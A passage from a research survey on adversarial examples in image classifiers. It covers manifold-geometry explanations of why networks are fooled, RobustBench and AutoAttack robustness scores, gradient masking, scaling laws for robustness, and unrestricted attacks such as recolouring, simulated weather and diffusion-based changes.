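Khoury and Hadfield-Menell make the off-manifold hypothesis precise. They call the set of all points within ε of the manifold its tubular neighbourhood. A classifier that is robust to every change of size up to ε must classify every point in this tube correctly. The tube has as many dimensions as pixel space, even if the manifold has far fewer.

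To vary the codimension, they placed two circles, of radius 1 and 3, in spaces with more and more dimensions. They trained networks to tell the circles apart, using 1,000 random points from each. The networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension grew, although the circles stayed the same. Most of the attacks pointed within 10° of perpendicular to the circle. The last column gives the calculated share of random directions that would fall within the same range.

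| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The attacks clearly tend to leave the manifold when the codimension is low. When it is high, almost every direction leads off the manifold, so the angle is no longer evidence of that tendency.

Adversarial training also can leave much of the tube unprotected, because it protects only a ball of radius ε around each training image. Suppose a point in the tube is at height h above a flat manifold, and the spot directly below it is at distance s from the nearest training image. By Pythagoras, that image's ball contains the point only if s² + h² ≤ ε². On the manifold h is zero, so a training image anywhere within ε is enough. But in high dimensions nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge. If the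 codimension is 1,000, half of the volume has h above 0.9993ε, where s would have to be less than about 0.037ε.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove a general bound on the share of the tube that the balls can cover. For a two-dimensional manifold of area A and N training points, it reduces to

2πε²N / (nA).

In their test case, the manifold is a pair of parallel squares, 20 by 20 and 2 apart. They chose 450 training points so that balls of radius 1 around them cover both squares. By the formula, the same balls cover at most 3.5% of the tube in 100 dimensions and at most 0.35% in 1,000.

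Networks trained adversarially on these points with ε = 1 still failed under smaller changes, and higher codimension made them easier to fool. Training on 6,498 points made them more robust, but not fully. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point was perfectly robust with only 450 points. The bound shows only that classifying points correctly inside the balls guarantees little about the rest of the tube. The uncovered share of the tube is not an error rate, because a network may well classify points there correctly too.

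Copying the label of the nearest training point works here because the squares have only two dimensions and the training points cover them densely. It failed on the two spheres in 500 dimensions, where training points were sparse. On MNIST, an attacker changed images by up to 0.5 in ℓ∞ distance to fool Mądry and colleagues' network. The network's accuracy on these images fell to 0%, while the nearest-label classifier was still 78% accurate. But attacks designed for the nearest-label classifier fooled it, and some of the altered digits began to look like other digits.

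The best boundary also depends on how we measure distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show this with two concentric spheres. In ℓ2 distance, the boundary that stays farthest from both is a sphere midway between them. In ℓ∞ distance, a ball is a cube, whose corners are much farther from its centre than its faces are. If we grow a cube outward from the inner sphere's pole, its corners therefore touch the outer sphere while the cube is still small, and the ℓ∞ boundary passes through the cube's centre at that size. With radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, that centre is only 0.033 from the inner sphere, compared with 0.15 for the midway boundary.

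No single boundary can therefore be the most robust in every distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to explain why Mądry and colleagues' network, trained for ℓ∞, fell to 35% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 0% under ℓ0 attacks. They think the network did what it was trained to do, which was to resist ℓ∞ attacks, whereas other researchers had called the result overfitting.

### How many dimensions do images have?

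These arguments matter for photographs only if the codimension is high. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the dimension of several image collections from the distances between neighbouring images. If images fill a k-dimensional surface evenly, the number within a distance r of a given image grows as rᵏ, so doubling the distance takes in twice as many neighbours on a curve and four times as many on a sheet.

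Their estimates were 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. The ranges come from varying the number of neighbours from 3 to 20. To check the method, they used an image generator to make pictures of dogs, varying only ten of its inputs, and the estimates settled at about ten.

No such check is possible for real photographs, and Pope and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of them may not resemble a sample from a manifold at all. The dimension estimates also depend on resolution, and were between 15 and 22 for pairs of ImageNet classes shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Still, even if the true dimensions were ten times higher than estimated, the codimension would be in the thousands for CIFAR-10 and above 150,000 for ImageNet.

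The group also found that a network needed almost the same number of training images to learn a task when the images were enlarged, but needed more when the manifold had more dimensions. This fits Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's view that the manifold is much easier to learn than the tube around it.

### The dimpled manifold

High codimension makes errors off the manifold possible but doesn't explain why networks make them there. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a mechanism in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. In the sheet-of-paper analogy, images of cats and bowls of guacamole are scattered over the sheet. Shamir et al. argue that the boundary between the classes lies almost flat against the sheet rather than cutting through it like a wall. The boundary dips just below the sheet at each cat and rises just above it at each bowl of guacamole.

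On this account, the decision boundary first moves close to the sheet during training, because each correction pushes it towards misclassified images. It then forms shallow dimples that put each image on the correct side. Each cat image ends up a small distance from a large region that the network labels "guacamole". The shift into that region is perpendicular to the sheet, so it looks like faint noise and not like guacamole. Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper.

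Small networks trained on a line in two dimensions and a plane in three did form such boundaries. For a CIFAR-10 network, Shamir and colleagues could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell during the first few rounds of training and then fluctuated, as the model predicts, but it was already small at the start.

They also compared attacks with an approximate image manifold, the surface formed by the images an autoencoder can produce. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. They split attacks into parts along and perpendicular to this surface, then ran new attacks confined to either the along-surface or the perpendicular directions. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used autoencoders trained on only two classes.

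| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the autoencoder's surface | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of an ordinary attack, divided by its part along the surface | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random direction | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Distance needed along the surface, relative to an ordinary attack | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Distance needed off the surface, relative to an ordinary attack | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

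Attacks that leave the surface need only slightly more distance than unrestricted ones, while attacks along it need about four to six times as much. This supports the off-manifold hypothesis but is weaker evidence for dimples. If a network is roughly linear near an image, restricting an attack to k random directions out of n multiplies the distance it needs by about √(n/k), which is the third row of the table. The measured distances along the surface exceed this baseline only for CIFAR-10, and are somewhat below it for MNIST and ImageNet. The number of off-manifold directions could therefore explain the results even if training does not tend to turn the boundary parallel to the manifold.

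### Searching along the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) looked for adversarial examples both on and off the data manifold in the same networks. They counted an altered image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the network misclassified it and its original class was still the most probable one.

The researchers created a manifold they could search by using a program that drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, resized and rotated them. They could search for errors by adjusting the program's settings instead of the pixels, so every result was a letter the program could have drawn. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they trained a separate image generator for each class and searched over its inputs.

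Ordinary attacks, with changes of up to 0.3 in ℓ∞ distance, left the manifold almost at right angles. The closest point on the letter manifold to an attacked image was nearly always the original image. But random noise would give much the same result, since only about 9% of a random step's length would run along six directions out of 784.

Searching along the manifold also revealed errors, though they were considerably harder to find. The changes that caused them altered features people could describe, such as the boldness of a letter, the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

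The more informative test varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, with five networks at each size. Attacks along the manifold succeeded less often as test error fell. The relationship was close for the letters and handwritten characters and looser for clothing, where the generator was less accurate. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except against adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold errors are ordinary mistakes, and that robustness to ordinary attacks is a largely separate property.

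Stutz's group counted errors on clean images, while Ford's group counted errors on noisy copies, nearly all of which lie off the manifold. This may be why the result seems to conflict with Ford and colleagues' finding that errors in noise predict the distance to the nearest error. Stutz's result also differs from the result for the two spheres, where robustness closely followed accuracy and an attack that never left the sphere found errors easily. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so there is only one direction in which to leave it, whereas there are probably thousands of directions in which to leave the manifold of natural images.

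Training on the errors found along the manifold improved ordinary accuracy, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller for images of clothing, where the generator approximated the manifold poorly. Training on errors found by searching over known changes, such as shifts and rotations, restored the benefit and worked better than applying the same changes at random. Adversarial training on ordinary attacks needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images as normal training to reach the same accuracy.

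### Small patterns that predict the class

Both hypotheses treat adversarial examples as mistakes, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that an attack changes patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker uses the allowed changes to make y × f(x) as small as possible for each image. A useful feature that fails this second test is "non-robust".

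In their main experiment, they trained a new network on slightly altered images with the attacker's chosen labels. These labels looked wrong to people. The test images were unaltered and correctly labelled.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

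The last row is the most striking. If every dog in training is labeled "cat", a network that relies on what people see should label test dogs as cats. Instead, these networks classified test images correctly far more often than they would have by guessing.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to. Normal training on these images produced a fairly robust network, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the training method.

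Shamir and colleagues have a geometric explanation for the wrongly labelled images. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below every cat and ε above every guacamole. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and labels it guacamole, and moves each guacamole up by 2ε and labels it a cat. The old boundary separates the moved images correctly under their new labels, so the second network can learn nearly the same boundary and still recognize ordinary cats.

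The two accounts differ more over why an attack on one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues expect this transfer between networks if the networks learn the same predictive patterns. They trained five network designs on the wrongly labelled images, and attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images. Shamir and colleagues leave transfer as their main open problem. Neither account has to cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use predictive patterns, and that a new network learns nothing useful from them.

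Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, present the features result as a challenge to the idea that adversarial examples are off-manifold artefacts. Shamir and colleagues consider the two views complementary and suggest that non-robust features correspond roughly to the off-manifold directions.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be right. Suppose an image has two independent features. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The first feature alone identifies 84% of images correctly and the second alone 98%, so the most accurate classifier relies heavily on the second. Yet changing the second feature by just over 0.025 makes this classifier label a typical cat as a dog. At a coarse scale, the images form a thin sheet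 and this change moves the cat off it, but at a finer scale the sheet has two layers, one for each class, and the change moves the cat towards the dog layer. Whether the result is "off the manifold" therefore depends on how thick we take the manifold to be.

### Why natural images don't settle the question

Nobody has an equation for the manifold of natural images, so researchers approximate it with the set of images a generative model can produce. The model's errors are often larger than the changes attacks make. In Shamir and colleagues' experiments, the average distance between a test image and the autoencoder's copy of it was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, while ordinary attacks needed distances of only about 1.0, 0.30 and 0.15. The paper also gives mean squared errors, which imply smaller gaps of about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9. Even by these smaller figures, unaltered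 photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are farther from the model's manifold than an attack moves them.

The problem would remain even with a perfect generative model. Rounding brightness to 256 levels moves a 224 by 224 colour image by about 0.44 in ℓ2 distance, about three times as far as the average ImageNet attack in that study. A manifold that contains real image files must be at least this thick, so an attacked image could lie well inside it.

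Some recent work studies this question in a network's representation space instead of pixel space. *GeoDetect* (2026) examines CLIP, a network that represents images and captions as points in a shared space. It finds that attacked images move away from the region that clean images occupy, mostly along directions in which clean images rarely vary. This could help detect attacks, but it doesn't show that attacked images are off the manifold in pixel space, because an image with an abnormal representation could still be a natural arrangement of pixels.

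The measurements by Salvatore and colleagues fit the off-manifold hypothesis better. If the images that a network confidently labels "cat" vary in almost every direction, they must extend far beyond images of real cats.

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) separates the question of which natural images are vulnerable from the question of whether a particular attack can find a route through the surrounding space. The debate tends to merge the two. For each natural image x, the paper defines φ(x) as the size of the smallest change that carries x across the decision boundary by any allowed route. The images with φ(x) ≤ δ form the "escape set", which is the set of natural images vulnerable at a budget δ. Vulnerable images can thus lie on the manifold while the altered images that fool the classifier lie off it. The paper offers a theoretical framework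 and reports no experiments on images.

### Large changes mostly lead to other plausible images

For small changes, most of the evidence favours the off-manifold hypothesis, at least in the sense that attacks have far more options off the manifold. An attacker who only has to preserve the content doesn't need to leave the manifold, because even a large change can move an image along it, and the test set attack doesn't change the image at all. For example, a camera could have produced a darker photograph, a broadcast with a wide border or a picture of a child with a painted moustache.

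Purification, a defence that moves every input to the nearest plausible image, would leave such pictures roughly where they are. The errors these pictures cause are more like those Stutz and colleagues found by rotating letters and removing collars. Those errors became rarer as the networks became more accurate.

Whether a picture counts as plausible also depends on the collection. A digit on a grey background is unlike anything in MNIST, so a model of MNIST digits might turn the background black again and defeat the attack. A filter on a social media site can't rely on this defence, because it has to accept photographs, drawings, screenshots and pictures that users have already edited.

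## How well do current classifiers withstand small bounded changes?

Changes that people can hardly see usually preserve an image's content, so a classifier must withstand them to be robust to all changes that preserve content. A classifier that does so might still fail under other content-preserving changes. Robustness to small changes also has the most consistent record of scores, which makes it possible to follow progress since 2018.

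### How researchers keep score

The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) presents a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Its instructions include a small example that tests a network from 2019 on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network's accuracy was 92% before any attack, 58% after a basic gradient attack, and 52% after AutoAttack's two gradient attacks. Both attacks were run on the same network, so the 6-point difference between them came entirely from AutoAttack's better search for changes that cause errors.

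The leaderboard accepts a defence only if its gradients are generally not zero, it always gives the same answer for the same image, and it doesn't run an optimization while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make errors harder for gradient attacks to find without removing them. AutoAttack can miss errors even when a defence follows the rules, so Croce and colleagues also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence. They want the leaderboard to show the best available estimate of each network's robustness.

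### Why early scores were often too high

A gradient attack works only if the gradient leads towards errors. In gradient masking, a defence makes the gradient vanish or vary at random, so the attack fails even though the errors are still there.

An early version of the leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists four defences from 2019 and 2020, two of which had appeared at major conferences, with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35% on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network with no defence scores 0%.

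Tests with weak attacks still overstate robustness. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) describes CIFAR-10 classifiers built on the internal features of an image generator, without adversarial training. One was 77% accurate both on ordinary images and under a ten-step gradient attack. Its accuracy fell to 49% under a 20-step attack and to 5% under AutoAttack.

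The ten-step attack was too weak, because a network with no defence kept 52% accuracy under it and 0% under AutoAttack. Some of the other results are inconsistent. One classifier kept 44% accuracy under a gradient attack of the kind AutoAttack includes but 56% under AutoAttack, which should be at least as strong. The researchers may have used different images or settings in the two tests.

Some defences need a special attack to test them. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a classifier that compares an image's features with a typical set of features for each class. The classifier updates these typical features using another classifier's labels for the images it is processing. When one of those labels changes, the result of the comparison jumps, and the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. Wang therefore attacks several smoother substitute networks and tries the resulting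 images on the real defence.

A 2024 defence called Ensemble everything everywhere combined a network's predictions for noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. It appeared to rival the best adversarially trained networks. Later that year, Jie Zhang and colleagues showed that its randomness and its way of combining predictions masked the gradients. Standard attacks, adapted to the defence, removed most of its apparent robustness.

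### The best results so far

The table gives robust accuracy, with accuracy on ordinary images in brackets. The 2018 result is for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which Croce and colleagues later tested with AutoAttack. The leaderboard's oldest results for the other two tests are from 2019.

| Test | Early result | Top of the leaderboard | Wu and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 44.0% (87.1%), 2018 | 73.7% (93.7%) | 75.0% (95.8%) |
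| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 66.4% (89.1%), 2019 | 85.0% (95.5%) | 86.1% (97.0%) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 29.2% (62.6%), 2019 | 59.7% (78.6%) | not tested |

The top CIFAR-10 entry for ℓ∞ is the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which Wang still listed first in June 2026. It has roughly 365 million parameters, judging by the sizes of similar networks, and its training data combined real images with 300 million distinct generated ones. The top ℓ2 entry has 267 million parameters. The best ImageNet network is a large transformer, a design that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate.

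The higher CIFAR-10 scores come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. Their model is also a transformer, with about as many parameters as the ℓ2 leader. Transformers had done worse than older designs on small datasets, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training data.

Their experiments with a smaller transformer support this. Trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, it had a robust accuracy of 56.9% under a 40-step attack. When nine in ten training images came from a generator, robust accuracy rose to 73.8%, and accuracy on ordinary images rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. Increasing training from 2,000 to 10,000 rounds also raised the large transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack from 72.2% to 75.0%.

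Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The best ℓ∞ score rose by about 22 percentage points between the 2018 network and October 2020, but by only nine points after that. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher score of 75.3% for a 2024 defence called MeanSparse, but this figure is doubtful because the leaderboard's own list of models gives 73.1%.

According to these results, an attacker can make the best CIFAR-10 network misclassify a quarter of test images using changes that are hard to see. For ImageNet, the figure is about 40%, although the network misclassifies about half of those images without any attack.

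### The cost on ordinary images

Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. Bunzel compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with networks trained in the usual way. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary networks reach 99.5%, while the ten most robust networks in the ℓ∞ test average 93.7%. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures are 91.0% and 77.9%.

Part of this gap comes from differences in network design. Where Bunzel could compare networks with identical designs, the robust ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less on ImageNet. These averages include older, weaker defences.

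Robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images, which helps an attacker who submits such images and waits for a mistake. On images like those in CIFAR-10, this would take about 200 attempts on average against the best ordinary network, but about 16 against a typical one of the top ten robust networks.

Before 2025, the robust classifier that lost the least accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images combined an ordinary network with a robust one. It was 95.2% accurate on ordinary images and 69.7% accurate under attack. Wu and colleagues' transformer is more accurate on both, so the loss is now smaller, but it hasn't been eliminated.

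### What more computing power would achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far larger networks and more data could raise the CIFAR-10 score. They trained networks of eight sizes, with between 6 and 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to the results:

L = A/N^α + B(1 + F)^ζ/D^β + E(1 + F)^η

Here L is the loss on test images, which combines performance with and without an attack. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. F is a standard measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, with 0 for a perfect match. The other letters are constants fitted to the results.

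Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second. The third term is the minimum loss, which remains however large N and D become. It was 0.56 with one of the better generators used. With perfect generated images, it would be 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formula correctly predicted results for two generators left out of the fit. It fitted poorly for the generator with the least realistic images. A more complicated formula, tried for that reason, gave a similar minimum of 0.52.

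The scaling law also showed that the previous best network was too large for the data it had trained on. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6%, while the previous best, with 267 million, reached 70.7%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to 90% this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation their best network needed.

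### The human ceiling

The predicted plateau is close to the score of 90.5% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people. On average, their three human judges misread about 36% of the attacked images that had fooled the best network, or about 9.5% of the whole attacked test set. Removing the images that no longer fit their labels raises the estimated human score to 96.5%.

The match between the two figures could be a coincidence. The scaling law extrapolates far beyond any trained network, and it covers only one family of networks and one training method. The human estimate comes from images designed to fool a network, and images designed to fool people might lower it. Other researchers estimated ceilings between about 82% and 94% from the geometry of CIFAR-10, but these don't show whether the match is a coincidence either.

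However, the ceiling doesn't explain most of the remaining errors. Even on the images that still fit their labels, the best network in the study scored 79.5%, 17 points below the estimate for people.

Since 2024, researchers have improved the score mainly by changing the method. Wu and colleagues changed the network's design. Stalder and colleagues kept the older design but added noise to each image and then repeatedly smoothed it with an edge-preserving filter. After adversarial training on 50 million generated images, their network scored 74.3% under AutoAttack and 73.0% under a version that averages over the random noise. Training it took about 35% of the computation used to train Bartoldson and colleagues' best network.

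However, the defence was only 90.1% accurate on ordinary images, and its randomness breaks the leaderboard's rules. Stalder and colleagues also suspect that the filter masks gradients to some extent. Their defence seemed especially strong against changes larger than 8/255, but most of this advantage disappeared when they designed an attack to get around the filter.

Applying the filter repeatedly is also one way to use more computation when classifying an image. A smaller network that applied the filter 50 times to each image scored 63.7% under the averaging attack, and another that applied it 80 times scored 67.2%. The second network also used more passes in training, so the gain may not come only from the extra passes during classification.

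### Larger budgets and other distances

Scores fall quickly as the allowed change grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives AutoAttack results for small networks trained with a ten-step attack.

| ℓ∞ budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.0% | 23.8% |
| 12/255 | 33.3% | 15.6% |
| 16/255 | 22.3% | 10.9% |
| 32/255 | 11.5% | 4.1% |

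CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 cuts accuracy by more than half in both collections. At 32/255, the CIFAR-10 network does little better than guessing. Attacked images at 32/255 often look like another class, so some of this decline doesn't reflect real errors. At 16/255, many images still show their original content, so most of the loss there probably does.

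Changing the distance measure also lowers accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points across ten CIFAR-10 networks. This appears to be the drop in accuracy when the attacker can choose the distance measure that hurts the network most. The figure is rough, because the paper's reference table lists one network's robust accuracy as 64.6%, while Croce and colleagues list it as 60.7%.

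Khoury and Hadfield-Menell showed that no single boundary can be the most robust in every distance, so such a drop is expected. A real attacker has no reason to keep to the distance that a defender trained for, so the lowest score across several distances is more informative than the score for one.

### Models trained on images and text

The networks on the leaderboard can only assign labels from a fixed list. Vision-language models learn from far larger collections of images and text and can answer questions about almost any image, so they might have learned something closer to human vision.

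Salvatore and colleagues tested this with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with captions. They started from random noise and changed it until CLIP scored its match with a caption at 0.6 or more. Real photographs usually score only about 0.3 with a simple caption such as "an image of a cat". The resulting images still looked like noise to people.

For the caption "a photo of a bedroom", these images varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A caption of meaningless letters gave a similar result. Training CLIP on a vast collection of captioned pictures evidently didn't make it reject static. The experiment didn't limit the size of the changes, but small changes had already fooled CLIP in earlier work.

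Adversarially trained networks did somewhat better in the same study. For a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 71%, a search that started from noise sometimes produced a recognizable horse, dog or deer. However, even the most robust networks assigned a single class to images that varied in about 250 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class by the same measure.

In Bartoldson and colleagues' human study, GPT-4 correctly classified 44% of the attacked images, compared with about 64% for people. This is more encouraging, but it is weaker evidence because the attack targeted a different network. The result shows how well the attack transfers, and an attack aimed at GPT-4 itself could have lowered its accuracy further. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and much stronger models have replaced it.

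In a 2025 position paper, Javier Rando and colleagues argued that progress has been slow even on small bounded changes, and that weak evaluations have often held it back. They expect progress to be even harder for general-purpose language models, because the security problems are less clearly defined and both defences and tests are harder to design. With CIFAR-10, a tester only has to check whether the model chose the correct label out of ten, but when a model describes a picture in free text, the tester must first decide which descriptions count as errors.

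## How well do current classifiers withstand large changes that keep the content?

People can usually recognize a photograph after someone tilts it, recolours it or lays a pattern over it. Most of these changes alter the image far more than the standard tests allow.

Some researchers apply a fixed set of such changes to every image. Others search for the tint, angle or pattern that causes a particular classifier to make the most errors, and they usually measure much lower accuracy.

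### Overlays, corruptions and changes of style

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 networks on six categories of fixed changes. Five categories altered ImageNet photographs with two kinds of semi-transparent geometric mask, added objects, random perturbations and common corruptions. The sixth used artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. For each network, the study measured the share of correctly classified images that the network got wrong after each change, and averaged this share over the six categories.

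The best network, DINOv2-G, which learned its features from unlabelled photographs, failed on 10.3% of images. Networks trained in the usual way, on labelled images, failed on an average of 34.3%, although one, Swinv2-L, failed on only 16.8%.

More training data helped slowly. For a network trained on x images, the fitted success rate, in percent, is

55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀ x.

This formula gives a failure rate of about 36% for 1.2 million training images and 23% for 22 billion, the smallest and largest training sets in the study. Part of even this decline comes from network size, because the larger networks tended to have more training data. DINOv2-G failed far less often than the roughly 30% the formula predicts for its training set, which was about 155 times smaller than the largest. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute much of the difference to careful selection of the training images.

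Six participants sorted masked photographs into ten classes, with 25 photographs at each of four mask strengths. Their average accuracy stayed above 93%, even when the masks were half opaque. Several networks, limited to the same ten classes, got much worse with even the faintest masks. The panel was small and the classes were easy to tell apart, but the participants' accuracy supports the claim that these masks keep the content.

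DINOv2-G's 10.3% failure rate was measured on changes made without any search, so an attacker who tried several changes on the same image would succeed more often.

### Rotation, shift and viewpoint

A combined rotation and shift is described by only three numbers: an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance. A tester can therefore search the combinations by brute force. Testing 31 angles, five horizontal positions and five vertical positions, for example, gives 775 versions of each image. If a network misclassifies only one version in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will still misclassify at least one version of 54% of images.

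Logan Engstrom and colleagues used brute-force search over rotations and shifts and found that leading networks were vulnerable to these changes, a result Zimmerli and colleagues cite. That result is older than most of the networks in the 2025 study, which did not search over angles and positions.

A change of viewpoint is harder to test. A single photograph doesn't show the far side of a teapot, so the tester needs a three-dimensional model, more photographs or an image generator to synthesize the missing parts.

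### Attacks that the defender did not expect

Defenders often train a network on the same kind of attack that they later use to test it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced the benchmark ImageNet-UA to measure what happens when the attack is new. The first version had six attacks:

- One limits the sum of all the pixel changes (ℓ1 distance).
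- "Elastic" bends the picture, moving neighbouring pixels together.
- "JPEG" changes the image in the compressed form that JPEG files use.
- "Fog" and "Snow" add simulated weather.
- "Gabor" covers the image with a striped noise pattern.

Each attack uses gradients to search for the most harmful version of a change. Random fog and snow hardly affected the classifiers, but optimized fog and snow made them misclassify images with high confidence. Light snowflakes with an optimized intensity and direction did more damage than heavy random snowfall.

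The benchmark compares each network with networks trained against the attack in question. For one attack, the score is

100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies that training on that attack achieved).

A score of 100 therefore means that a network does as well against an unfamiliar attack as networks trained against that attack. The last column of the table averages this score over the six attacks. The networks classified photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

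| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Score on ℓ∞ attacks | Score on unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ of 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ of 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 of 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training on small changes tripled the score on unforeseen attacks, so some of the protection carries over. But increasing the ℓ∞ budget from 4/255 to 16/255 raised the score on ℓ∞ attacks and lowered it on the others, so a defender who looked only at the standard ℓ∞ test would have chosen the wrong network. Even the best network in the table was only about half as accurate as networks trained against each specific attack.

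How robust a network appears also depends on the strength of the attack. One network trained on ℓ2 changes seemed to resist slight bending of the image, but it did not resist stronger bending. Kang and colleagues therefore included strong attacks, but stopped increasing the strength if the images began to confuse people.

In 2023, Max Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark in a later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which provides nineteen gradient-based attacks and a new summary score, UA2. The paper also notes that research still concentrates on defences trained against the attacks used to test them. The scores in the table are from 2019 and predate the networks now at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, so they may understate how much protection carries over today.

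### Recolouring

The simplest recolouring attack, SemanticAdv, shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture but keeps its brightness. It tries up to 1,000 shifts to find one that causes an error. In 2018, the attack cut the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks to below 10%.

Two later attacks recolour parts of the picture separately. The first, cAdv, gives misleading colour hints to a network that colourizes images. The second, Natural Color Fool (NCF), divides the picture into segments, such as sky or wall, and gives each one colours that occur in real photographs of similar things.

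Two recent studies ran all three attacks with full access to a ResNet-50, a common type of network. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, and *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) attacked one adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

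| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 88.0% | 14.2% |
| cAdv | 97.2% | 30.8% |
| NCF | 91.4% | 92.2% |

Fazlija's group chose photographs that the network already classified correctly with high confidence, while Jiang's figures include about 7% that the network got wrong even without an attack. Because the photographs differed, only the large differences between the results are informative. These suggest that training on small changes protects considerably against the first two attacks but gives no protection against NCF, much as it gave none against the 2018 attack on digit backgrounds.

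### Pictures rebuilt by a generator

Most new unrestricted attacks use a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise in many steps. The attacker runs these steps backwards to turn a photograph into a noisy code, then uses gradients from a substitute classifier to adjust the code. The diffusion model turns the adjusted code back into a picture. A small adjustment can alter textures, edges and background objects at once, so the pixel distance from the original photograph may be large.

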